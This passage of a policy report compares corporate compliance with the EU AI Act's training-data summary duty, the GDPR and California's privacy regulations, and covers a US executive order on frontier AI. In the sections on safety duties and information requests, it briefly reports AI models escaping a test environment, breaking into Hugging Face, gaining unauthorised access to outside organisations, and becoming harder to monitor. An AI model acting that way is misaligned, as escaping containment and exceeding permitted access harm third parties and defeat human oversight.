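The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train a model, so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. The Commission acknowledged that the public had little information about where training data came from, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice on the website of Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

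Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the template as a six-page document in three parts:

- General information identifies the provider and the model, gives the date the model reached the EU market, and puts the amount of each kind of training data into one of three bands.
- The list of data sources covers public datasets, private datasets, material collected by crawlers, users' data, AI-generated data and anything else.
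- The part on data processing asks how the provider respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content.

The bands are so wide that a model trained on 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) falls into the same one as a model trained on 9 trillion, which is 4,500 times as much text. Open Future, which had proposed exact figures, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had watered down much of the detail.

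The item on websites is probably the most useful to copyright holders. A provider that crawled the web must summarise the most relevant domain names, which Open Future describes as the top 10% by volume of content. A newspaper could use the list to see whether its site was a major source. Developers were confused about this item's scope, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

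### How many summaries appeared

OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed the Code. By 9 December 2025, they had released GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models without a summary that followed the template. Open Future found only short descriptions in the models' technical documents. OpenAI used a single sentence to say that the training data included public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers.

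In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from other developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, Bria AI and SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration. They also assessed a sparse document on Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not use its title. Phi-4 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 came out before August 2025, so their developers did not have to publish summaries for them until August 2027.

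*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, which the news site Tech Policy Press published in early March, still reported nothing from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

That changed before enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries by 7 August and estimated that 20 models lacked one. The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong. Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

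The share of models with a summary hardly changed between the two counts, from 66% in August (39 of 59) to 63% in the later count (80 of 126). Neither figure is a true compliance rate, because one summary can cover a whole family of models. The later count also includes 12 summaries for Microsoft models from before August 2025, including Phi-1, Phi-2 and Phi-4. These summaries were not yet due, and Microsoft would have faced no fine for waiting.

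Google had the most models on the later missing list, with 14, while Anthropic had six and OpenAI four. In August, the Lab had found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax's, but it later added others from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. It did not list GPT-5, the model Open Future complained about, as either published or missing, so the tracker does not show whether that model legally needed a summary.

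### OpenAI's summaries before and after enforcement

OpenAI placed GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). The summary is marked "v1" and gives its last update as 30 July 2026, which was 231 days after the launch and three days before enforcement began.

However, a summary's last update may not be the date it was first published. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is also marked "v1" and gives 29 July as its last update. According to AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), the copy the Lab assessed on 9 July was dated 26 June, so OpenAI had evidently changed the document without changing the version number.

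The GPT-5.2 summary could also have appeared before 30 July, but researchers had found nothing from OpenAI by early March. Unless they overlooked the summary, it was about 11 to 33 weeks late.

| Model | On the EU market | Earliest known date on the summary | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
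| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 |

The Lab's page gives 7 August 2025 as GPT-5.5's publication date, but that was the launch of GPT-5. The table uses OpenAI's own dates.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated one day before the model's launch. The threat of a fine may have made OpenAI more punctual, but the summary was also easy to write by then, because most of its wording repeats the GPT-5.2 summary with a new model name.

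The answers did not become much more specific either. In the template's section for the most relevant domain names, all three summaries list the same categories, such as "legal and government resources", and no websites. OpenAI ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had licensing agreements with copyright holders, and wrote that it had broad partnerships.

Some of OpenAI's models still had no summary after enforcement began. The Lab lists the summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra as missing, although OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna. The Lab accepts that OpenAI may not need a separate summary for Sol if Luna is Sol's base model, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is.

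### How the Lab grades summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template down into 242 points to check. An evaluator gives each point a mark s of 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. Each point also has a weight w, which is higher for more important information. The score for a group of points is

score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

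For example, if a point with a weight of 3 gets 0 and two points with a weight of 1 get 1 and 0.5, the score is 100 × 1.5 / 5, or 30%.

The points determine two grades, each from A+ to F, for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (how easily people can obtain and understand it). GPT-5.5's summary scored 67.6% for transparency, a C+, and 47.5% for usefulness, a D+. It did worst on public datasets, where it scored 7.7% for usefulness because it named only one large dataset, the web archive Common Crawl.

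A low grade does not prove a breach of the Act, because the researchers counted optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward providers that disclosed more than the minimum. One researcher marked each summary and another checked the marks, so they did not score independently. The overall figures also do not quite match the published method. According to the paper, the overall score is the average of the section scores, but for GPT-5.5 that would make usefulness 58%. The website apparently gives some sections more weight than others.

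Developers still differ widely. Of the 64 summaries graded in the tracker, 11 earned at least a B+ for usefulness, and most of these came from small or open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. All 17 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta earned a D+. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code and Meta had refused, so signing made no visible difference to this grade.

Some of the best performers also had less to disclose. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, for instance, so it could leave many questions about web crawling blank without losing points.

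### What the providers left out

In August the Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but not which version. Common Crawl regularly releases new versions of its archive, so a copyright holder needs to know the version to check whether it contains a particular page. Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their own crawlers, and website owners need those names to block the crawlers.

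The Lab also criticised vague wording. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which does not tell readers whether it used them for that model. Google published one summary for a family of models, even though the researchers saw significant differences between the models. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models.

Even finding the documents took effort. The Act requires providers to publish them alongside the model, but OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. The Lab concluded that most providers were treating the requirement as a formality to avoid real compliance, but the documents alone cannot establish that motive. The missing domain names are much stronger evidence of a breach than the placement of the summaries, because the template explicitly asks for domain names.

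### Why the large developers were late

In January 2026 Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, as Blankvoort and colleagues report. Mistral did not respond. The explanation had some basis, since the Commission had published the template only nine days before the duty began and the item on domain names was hard to interpret. But six months had passed by January, and four other developers had already completed the template. A company unsure about the domain name item could also have answered the others.

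Open Future suggested two other motives. The companies may have been waiting for a competitor to publish first, knowing that nobody could fine them until August. They may also have been reluctant to show that they all trained on much the same material from the public web.

Fear of copyright lawsuits may have been another motive, since a list of websites could help copyright owners prove that a company had used their work. The Lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. This motive would explain why OpenAI published on time once fines became possible but still named no websites. If uncertainty about the template had been the main problem, OpenAI's later summaries should have become more specific as it learned what the Commission wanted.

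### Safety duties, which are harder to check

There seems to be no comparable study of how companies followed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Researchers would find it very hard to do one, because providers of the most capable models send their safety documents to the AI Office and publish only part of what they contain. The closest evidence comes from incidents that became public.

In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to submit the incident report the Act required. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU when one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Both incidents took place before the Commission could impose a fine, but two cases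 are too few to measure how reliably companies report without that threat.

The Commission's independent scientific advisers worry that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In an open letter in November, which Uuk summarises, several organisations argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

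### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Press reports give later dates because they describe later announcements. Euractiv wrote on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers "this week". On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported the requests and included a written statement from Virkkunen.

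Reports differ on which questions the roughly 30 companies received. Euractiv described two sets. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, what access they gave external evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, an Italian wire story, instead reported that about 30 companies received questions on security, transparency and copyright together. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions. The larger group therefore seems to have faced mainly copyright questions, and only the leading developers the additional safety questions.

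If a company does not reply to a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, notes that refusing a request can lead to a fine on its own, so the Commission does not have to prove another breach first. Requests also take far fewer resources than testing models. According to Stan, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began.

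The Commission became blunter in September. On the 11th, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were named as recipients of formal requests on 14 October. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

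It is unclear whether the two companies received their requests in August or later. Virkkunen described the same three safety topics in October as in August, which suggests a single round of requests. But in August she said the Commission was not sending requests to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some. Regnier said in September that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Office may have questioned them informally at first and sent formal requests later.

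Uuk reports that the Commission asked both companies further questions in November about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked for information on reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The incidents happened while the companies were testing their models. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly did not apply to such testing, and that lawmakers had never foreseen agents escaping from a test. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service.

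An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

The wording of the Act gives each side some support. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a model that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world. But the Act's definition of such testing implies that the developer planned it to gather data, which does not fit an accidental escape.

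The Commission also told Tech Policy Press that a provider's safety duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, beginning with the large pre-training run. This argument is strongest when the model being tested is a new version of one already on sale. If both come from the same pre-training run, they legally count as one model, so the developer could not easily claim that the new version was not yet on the market. The argument is weaker for a wholly new, unreleased model.

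Experts quoted by Soares disagree about how far the AI Office's powers extend. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing and resources. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus, because lawmakers built the Act around products entering a market. A recall has little effect on a model that nobody can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, one of the researchers behind the study of training summaries, adds that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is now using another.

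OpenAI's RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents took place before 2 August 2026. Even if the Commission is right that the Act covers escaped models, a fine for the incidents themselves would face the same objection as a fine for a late training summary. The Commission would have a stronger case for penalising something that happened after that date, such as a misleading answer to its questions or a failure to correct the security weaknesses that the incidents exposed.

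## Preparing for the GDPR and for California's privacy rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave companies two years to prepare, and its duties and fines both took effect on 25 May 2018. California's privacy statutes, by contrast, took effect before the state had finished the regulations that explained them. Researchers could measure the response to the GDPR unusually well, because anyone can load a website, read its privacy policy and record which other companies receive data from it.

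### Two years' notice and late guidance

The GDPR entered into force on 24 May 2016. It replaced a 1995 directive, so many of its duties already existed in some form. But it gave people stronger rights over their data and allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. One is consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Others include performing a contract with the person and pursuing the company's "legitimate interests", if the person's rights do not outweigh them.

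Companies had to work out what these words required. For example, a website owner needed to know whether a visitor consented by continuing to scroll. National data protection authorities answered such questions jointly through the Article 29 Working Party. It released draft guidelines on consent on 12 December 2017 and took comments until 23 January, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. WilmerHale's *The Article 29 Working Party Releases Draft Guidelines on Consent and Transparency* notes that draft guidelines on what companies must tell people came out the same day. The Working Party finalized its *Guidelines on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2018) on 10 April 2018, 45 days before the deadline.

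The European Commission published its guidance for companies and governments, *Stronger protection, new opportunities*, in January 2018. In 2020 the Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, revised the consent guidelines because people were still unsure whether scrolling counted as consent and whether consent was valid when given at a "cookie wall", which shuts out visitors who refuse cookies.

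The EU never adopted the ePrivacy Regulation, which was meant to accompany the GDPR. The Commission proposed it in January 2017 to replace an older directive that has required websites since 2009 to get consent before storing cookies they do not strictly need. The regulation would have applied from the same day as the GDPR, but Parliament and the member states could not agree on a text, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. A company that had put off redesigning its cookie notices until the new rules were clear would by then have waited eight years.

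The authorities were not ready either. In a Reuters survey published that May, 17 of 24 said they still lacked the money or legal powers to do their new job (Carrier Management, 2018).

### How many companies were ready

The British government surveyed 1,519 businesses about the GDPR between October and December 2017, five to eight months before the deadline. DCMS's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2018* (2018) found that 38% had heard of the law, and 27% of those, or about one in ten of all businesses, had changed how they operated because of it. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, 80% had heard of it, and 55% of those, or about 44% of all large businesses, had made changes.

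A survey released in April 2018 gave a more favourable picture. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, which sponsored it, reported that 52% of companies expected to comply by the deadline and 40% only afterwards, while 8% did not know when they would. The researchers questioned 1,003 people, 582 in the United States and 421 in Europe, according to MarTech's *Are most companies ready for GDPR?* (2018). MarTech described 60% of companies as ready, but that figure counts the 8% that did not know as compliant.

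The two surveys covered very different companies. The British sample included firms with as few as two employees, whereas the companies in the law firm's survey had an average compliance budget of $13 million a year. Respondents also had reason to be optimistic about their own work, and the law firm sells compliance advice, so it had an incentive to publicise how much remained to be done.

According to IAPP's *New study highlights lack of GDPR preparedness*, companies with 5,000 to 25,000 employees were the best prepared for the GDPR, ahead of both smaller and larger ones. The largest companies can afford more lawyers, but they also have more systems to change. Banks and other financial companies were ahead of retailers and manufacturers, perhaps because they were used to close supervision.

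British businesses did much of their GDPR work after the first survey. Multiplying that survey's percentages gives about 5% that had changed their cyber security because of the GDPR by late 2017. When the government repeated the survey in the last three months of 2018, 30% had done so, according to Action Fraud's *Businesses and charities urged to take action to prevent cyber attacks* (2019). Some of these businesses may have acted only after the deadline.

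### Privacy policies changed in the last month

Surveys depend on what managers know and are willing to admit. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, looked at the websites themselves. Between January and October 2018, they scanned the 500 most visited sites in each of the 28 EU member states, 6,759 in all, 12 times. They used the Internet Archive to find earlier versions of the privacy policies.

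To detect changes, they split each policy into sentences and compared two versions by the formula

S = sentences in both versions / distinct sentences in either version.

If a company keeps all 40 sentences of its old policy and adds 10, S is 40/50, or 0.8. A score below 1 means the text has changed.

About half the websites updated their policies in the month before 25 May 2018. If each site had made one update at a random time in the two years before that date, about 4% would have updated in any given month. More than 60% had changed nothing in 2016 or 2017. Another 118 sites that had not changed their policies since early 2016 updated them in the month after the deadline.

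| Share of websites with | January 2018 | Just after 25 May 2018 | Further rise by autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A privacy policy | 79.6% | 84.5% | About 1 point |
| A cookie notice | 46.1% | 62.1% | About 1 point |

Public compliance clustered at the deadline. These dates do not show when companies began to prepare, because a company may spend a year examining its databases before it rewrites its privacy policy. But the British survey suggests that most smaller firms had not started by the end of 2017. Large companies probably worked over a longer period and published the result at the last moment.

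The average policy also grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018, although the GDPR requires concise information. The share of policies that mentioned "legitimate interest" rose from 7% to 19%, while the share that mentioned consent barely changed. Many companies seem to have looked for a legal ground that did not require them to ask permission.

Tracking changed much less than the documents did. In January the sites used an average of 3.5 outside services that an ad blocker would block, and Degeling and colleagues found no significant change by June. Only 37 sites had begun to wait for explicit consent before tracking visitors. Most cookie notices told people about tracking without giving them an easy way to refuse it. AI providers' training-content summaries fit the same pattern, since they appeared close to the date when fines became possible and named few sources.

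### Websites dropped vendors, then added them again

Most websites depend on outside vendors that place advertisements, host videos or count visitors. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each vendor and often passes on data that identify the visitor. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded these contacts on more than 27,000 popular sites. They scanned each site 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France.

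The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15%. Three-quarters of the fall happened between a scan on 23 and 24 May and the next one, which began on 25 May. Sites therefore made most of their cuts around the deadline, although many had updated their privacy policies weeks earlier. The likely reason is that a site that drops an advertising vendor a month early loses a month's income from it, while updating a privacy policy costs about the same in April as in May.

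By the end of the year the average number of vendors had returned to its earlier level. Advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, fell by 24% at first and were still 6% below their starting point in December.

Johnson and colleagues also measured how concentrated the market was. The standard index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … ,

where each s is one vendor's share of the market in per cent. Four equal vendors give 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one disappears and the others split its business, H rises to about 3,333. Across all kinds of vendor, H rose from 146 to 171 in the first week, an increase of 17%.

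Google and Facebook accounted for this increase. Without them, the index would have fallen by 6%. Google's share of all connections between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Both companies lost customers, but their competitors lost proportionally more. The share of sites using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. Sites may have thought Google offered a better product, or that a large vendor was more likely to comply.

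By December the overall index had also returned to almost exactly its old level. Advertising remained 6% more concentrated than before.

Two measurement problems make the size of the fall uncertain. Neither research team had a clean comparison group, because the GDPR also affects foreign sites that serve Europeans. Their software also never clicked "accept". *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) shows that such software misses any tracker that a site loads only after consent, so a site that starts asking for consent properly can look as if it has stopped tracking. This bias was probably small in 2018, since few sites waited for an answer before contacting their vendors. Degeling and colleagues, by contrast, found no fall in tracking, possibly because the teams counted different things. Johnson and colleagues included vendors of every kind and found the largest effect one week after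 the deadline.

### What the rebound suggests about slow enforcement

A website that cares only about money will drop a vendor if the expected fine is larger than what the vendor earns for it:

qF > b.

A site's owner gains by dropping a vendor when qF > b, where q is how much the vendor raises the probability of a fine, F is the size of the fine, and b is the vendor's value to the site. Suppose a vendor brings in €6,000 a year and the fine would be €1 million. If the owner believes in May that keeping the vendor raises the chance of a fine by 1 percentage point, the expected cost is €10,000 and the owner drops the vendor. If nobody has been fined by December and the owner lowers the estimate to 0.2 points, the expected cost falls to €2,000 and adding a vendor becomes profitable again.

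Events after the deadline fit this account. European regulators published critical reports about tracking but imposed no major fines on websites for it until December 2020, so companies had two and a half years to decide for themselves what was acceptable. That month, the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Johnson and colleagues describe these as the first GDPR penalties for cookies, though the CNIL based them on France's version of the older electronic privacy directive.

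Other explanations account for only part of the rebound. The number of vendors had been growing by about 6% a year, which would explain about a fifth of it. Better consent tools might have allowed sites to bring vendors back lawfully, but Johnson and colleagues attribute less than 2% of the recovery to them. Sites restored only a third of the connections they had cut, so most of the recovery came from vendors they had not used before.

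Sites whose visitors lived in countries with stricter regulators cut fewer vendors in May 2018 but also added fewer later. As in 2018, the number of vendors fell and concentration rose when the industry revised its consent system in autumn 2020, and again when a French enforcement deadline passed in spring 2021. These repeated falls are the best evidence that websites were responding to the threat of penalties, because ordinary industry growth would not have produced them.

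The GDPR bases fines on worldwide turnover, which also seems to have affected how many vendors sites cut. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share. This suggests that such fines, which the AI Act also uses, most strongly deter companies that earn little in the EU.

This evidence suggests that a burst of compliance just before enforcement of AI rules begins is a poor guide to how developers will behave a year later. A scan of these websites in the first week of June 2018 would have made the GDPR look like a lasting success, but by December they displayed more notices and used almost as many vendors as before enforcement began.

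### Facebook moves 1.5 billion users

Facebook used the last weeks of the transition to change which users the law would cover. Until then, all users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with its subsidiary in Ireland. The GDPR applies to data processing connected with a company's European establishment, even if both the processing and the user are outside Europe. Reuters' *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach of new EU* (2018) reported on 19 April that the law would have protected almost 1.9 billion Facebook users if it had taken effect the next day.

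Facebook planned to transfer 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to its American parent company in May. That would leave roughly 400 million users under the Irish company.

The company played down the change, saying in a statement, "We apply the same privacy protections everywhere" (SBS News, *Facebook user terms limit EU privacy law*, 2018). Earlier that month, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Reuters that Facebook would follow the European law globally "in spirit", but he did not commit to it as a worldwide standard.

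Even if Facebook gave everyone identical settings, the transfer meant that a user in Kenya could no longer rely on European rights through the contract with the Irish company, and Facebook could later withdraw a protection there without breaking EU law. Facebook had in effect replaced a legal duty to most of its users with a voluntary promise. The maximum fine stayed the same, since it depends on worldwide turnover, but Facebook could now be fined over its treatment of far fewer people. The main European decisions against the company in the following years concerned its European users, not the transfer.

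Facebook could divide its users by contract, but an AI provider would find that approach harder to copy. A provider that sells the same model everywhere cannot document the training data or test the model for dangerous abilities only for its European customers.

### Consent screens challenged on the first day

Facebook could not move its European users, so it asked them to review their privacy settings. DW's *What to expect from Facebook's privacy policy* (2018) reported in April that the new screens gave people more control but required them to accept the new terms to keep their accounts.

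On 25 May 2018, the first day the GDPR applied, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints against Facebook, its services Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google's Android. The group argued that people who must agree or lose a service have not consented freely. Facebook replied that it had spent 18 months preparing to comply with the law. In the proceedings that followed, it argued that it did not need consent for personalised advertising because this was part of the service its contract promised users.

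The CNIL decided first, fining Google €50 million in January 2019 after finding that the company had not clearly explained how it used data or obtained valid consent for personalised advertising. Facebook's case went to the Irish authority, because under the GDPR the authority in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead. The Irish authority at first accepted the argument about contracts, but other national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled it in December 2022. In January 2023, Ireland fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €390 million over Facebook and Instagram.

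That was more than four and a half years after the complaints. Spread over that period, the fine came to about €85 million a year, while Meta's revenue in Europe had grown to more than €20 billion a year. A regulator eventually found Facebook's reading of the law wrong, but acting on it until then was probably profitable. The reading was not absurd, since Ireland initially agreed with it.

### California's statutes and their late regulations

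California passed its Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in June 2018, three months after the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had misused data on tens of millions of people. The law lets people find out what data a business holds about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which extended these rights and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write regulations and enforce them.

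The California Court of Appeal's *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024) gives most of the dates in the table. The last approval date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act* (2025).

| Regulations | Deadline for writing them | Statute applied from | Statutory start of enforcement | Final approval |
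|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set under the CCPA | 1 July 2020 (originally 1 January) | 1 January 2020 | 1 July 2020 | August 2020 |
| Twelve subjects under Proposition 24 | 1 July 2022 | 1 January 2023 | 1 July 2023 | 29 March 2023 |
| Cyber security audits, risk assessments and automated decisions | 1 July 2022 | 1 January 2023 | 1 July 2023, but the agency promised to wait for the regulations | 23 September 2025 |

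Businesses were subject to the first statute for seven months before the state approved the regulations, and the Attorney General could enforce it during the last few weeks of that period. The state missed its deadline for every set of regulations.

### The court fight over enforcement

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business association, sued the day after the state approved regulations on the first 12 of the 15 subjects in Proposition 24. The statute had required final regulations by 1 July 2022 and set enforcement to begin on 1 July 2023. From that gap, the Chamber inferred that voters wanted businesses to have a year to adapt, and it asked the court to suspend enforcement until one year after the agency had finished the regulations on all 15 subjects. CalChamber Alert's *Sac Court* (2023) reports the Chamber's argument that it was unfair to enforce a law when businesses did not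 yet know the rules.

On 30 June 2023, one day before enforcement was due to begin, the trial court granted part of the request. The agency could not enforce a regulation until one year after its final approval, so businesses had until 29 March 2024 to comply with the regulations already approved. The older CCPA regulations stayed in force.

The appeal court reversed the ruling on 9 February 2024. A court can order an agency to do only what the law clearly requires, and Proposition 24 did not require the regulations to be complete before enforcement began. The judges wrote that the year between the deadline for the regulations and the start of enforcement might equally have been meant for businesses to adapt or for a new agency to hire staff and set up its procedures. Businesses also had some protection already, because the agency may consider how recently a rule took effect and whether a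 company tried in good faith to follow it. The judges noted that the Chamber had not explained why it waited nine months after the missed deadline to sue.

The Chamber lost on appeal but kept most of the delay it had won in the trial court. The agency did not ask the appeal court to suspend the trial court's order while the case continued, so the order stayed in effect for 223 of the 272 days between 1 July 2023 and 29 March 2024. The appeal ruling mattered more for later regulations, because each would otherwise have had an automatic year without enforcement.

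The two courts had to decide who should be worse off when an agency finishes its rules late. A fixed date leaves businesses less time to prepare, while a date that moves with the delay makes people wait longer for their rights. A moving date also gives businesses an incentive to slow the drafting, as did the flexible dates first proposed for the AI Act's high-risk rules.

### What the rules on automated decisions lost

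The agency published its first draft rules on automated decision-making technology in November 2023. The draft covered software that helps people make decisions as well as software that decides in their place, and expressly mentioned artificial intelligence. Businesses would have had to tell people before using such technology for important decisions, explain how it worked and usually let them opt out. Similar duties would have applied to profiling for behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements based on a person's past activity, and to monitoring employees or students.

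Technology and business groups lobbied heavily against the drafts. They argued that the agency was trying to regulate AI in general without a mandate. They asked it to cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement and to leave out advertising. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency to narrow the rules, while civil society groups wanted the rules to stay broad.

The agency's board approved the final text by five votes to none on 24 July 2025. According to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*, members had removed the references to artificial intelligence and behavioural advertising and allowed businesses to use automated decision-making technology in more situations. Mondaq's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations After Over a Year* (2025) adds that they had loosened people's right to opt out. The rules now cover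 only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care.

Under this definition, adding a human reviewer can take software outside California's rules, although the same "human veneer" would probably fail under the AI Act. If a recruiter understands a hiring program's ranking, reviews it and has the authority to reject it, California's rules do not apply. California's investigators will have to find out whether the recruiter really considers each applicant or just approves the list, and they cannot learn this from a company's written procedure.

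The business groups got much of what they asked for, and the direction of the changes is clearer than in the EU's Code of practice. Their influence is hard to separate from the governor's and from doubts inside the agency. Alastair Mactaggart, the board member who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, voted against advancing the draft in November 2024 because he thought it went too far.

The lobbying removed a right that individuals could have used, but it did not exempt advertising entirely. Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* reports that a business that sells or shares personal data must still assess the risks in writing. Californian law defines "sharing" as passing on data for behavioural advertising across different companies' services, so the duty covers that advertising.

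The regulations began to take effect on 1 January 2026, three and a half years after the deadline for writing them, according to Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025). Businesses that already use automated decision-making have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. The agency has meanwhile become more active. In September 2025 it approved a $1.35 million settlement with the retailer Tractor Supply, and its staff reported hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions in progress, with many of the businesses under investigation not yet aware of it, according to Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025).

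Businesses do not have to submit information on their 2026 and 2027 risk assessments until April 2028, unless the agency asks for an assessment earlier. For up to two years, the agency will therefore have to choose which businesses to ask without knowing which have done their assessments.

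## Gaps outside the EU: official requests, suspended fines and self-written frameworks

Governments outside the EU have also regulated AI before their rules were complete. In 2026 the US government asked developers to follow a framework it did not publish. South Korea put its AI law into force but suspended the fines. California required large developers to write and follow their own safety rules.

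### An executive order with no statute behind it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself impose new duties on companies, so this gap had no framework law. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

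Officials also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, for early access. The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, not from public release as press reports usually say. It does not limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so a developer that takes part could wait well over a month before releasing the model publicly.

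The order states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence. It also gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court.

Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the draft had allowed 90 days of access. Officials cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed the 30-day version. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

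Tillipman gives several reasons why companies welcomed an order that could not compel them. They would help write the framework's terms, and a voluntary scheme was the best argument against a mandatory one. They also wanted to sell to the government, which can favour participants when awarding contracts. Federal security checks for cloud services began as guidance and soon became, in practice, a condition of selling to agencies. Developers had also seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute earlier in the year.

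### Anthropic withdraws two models

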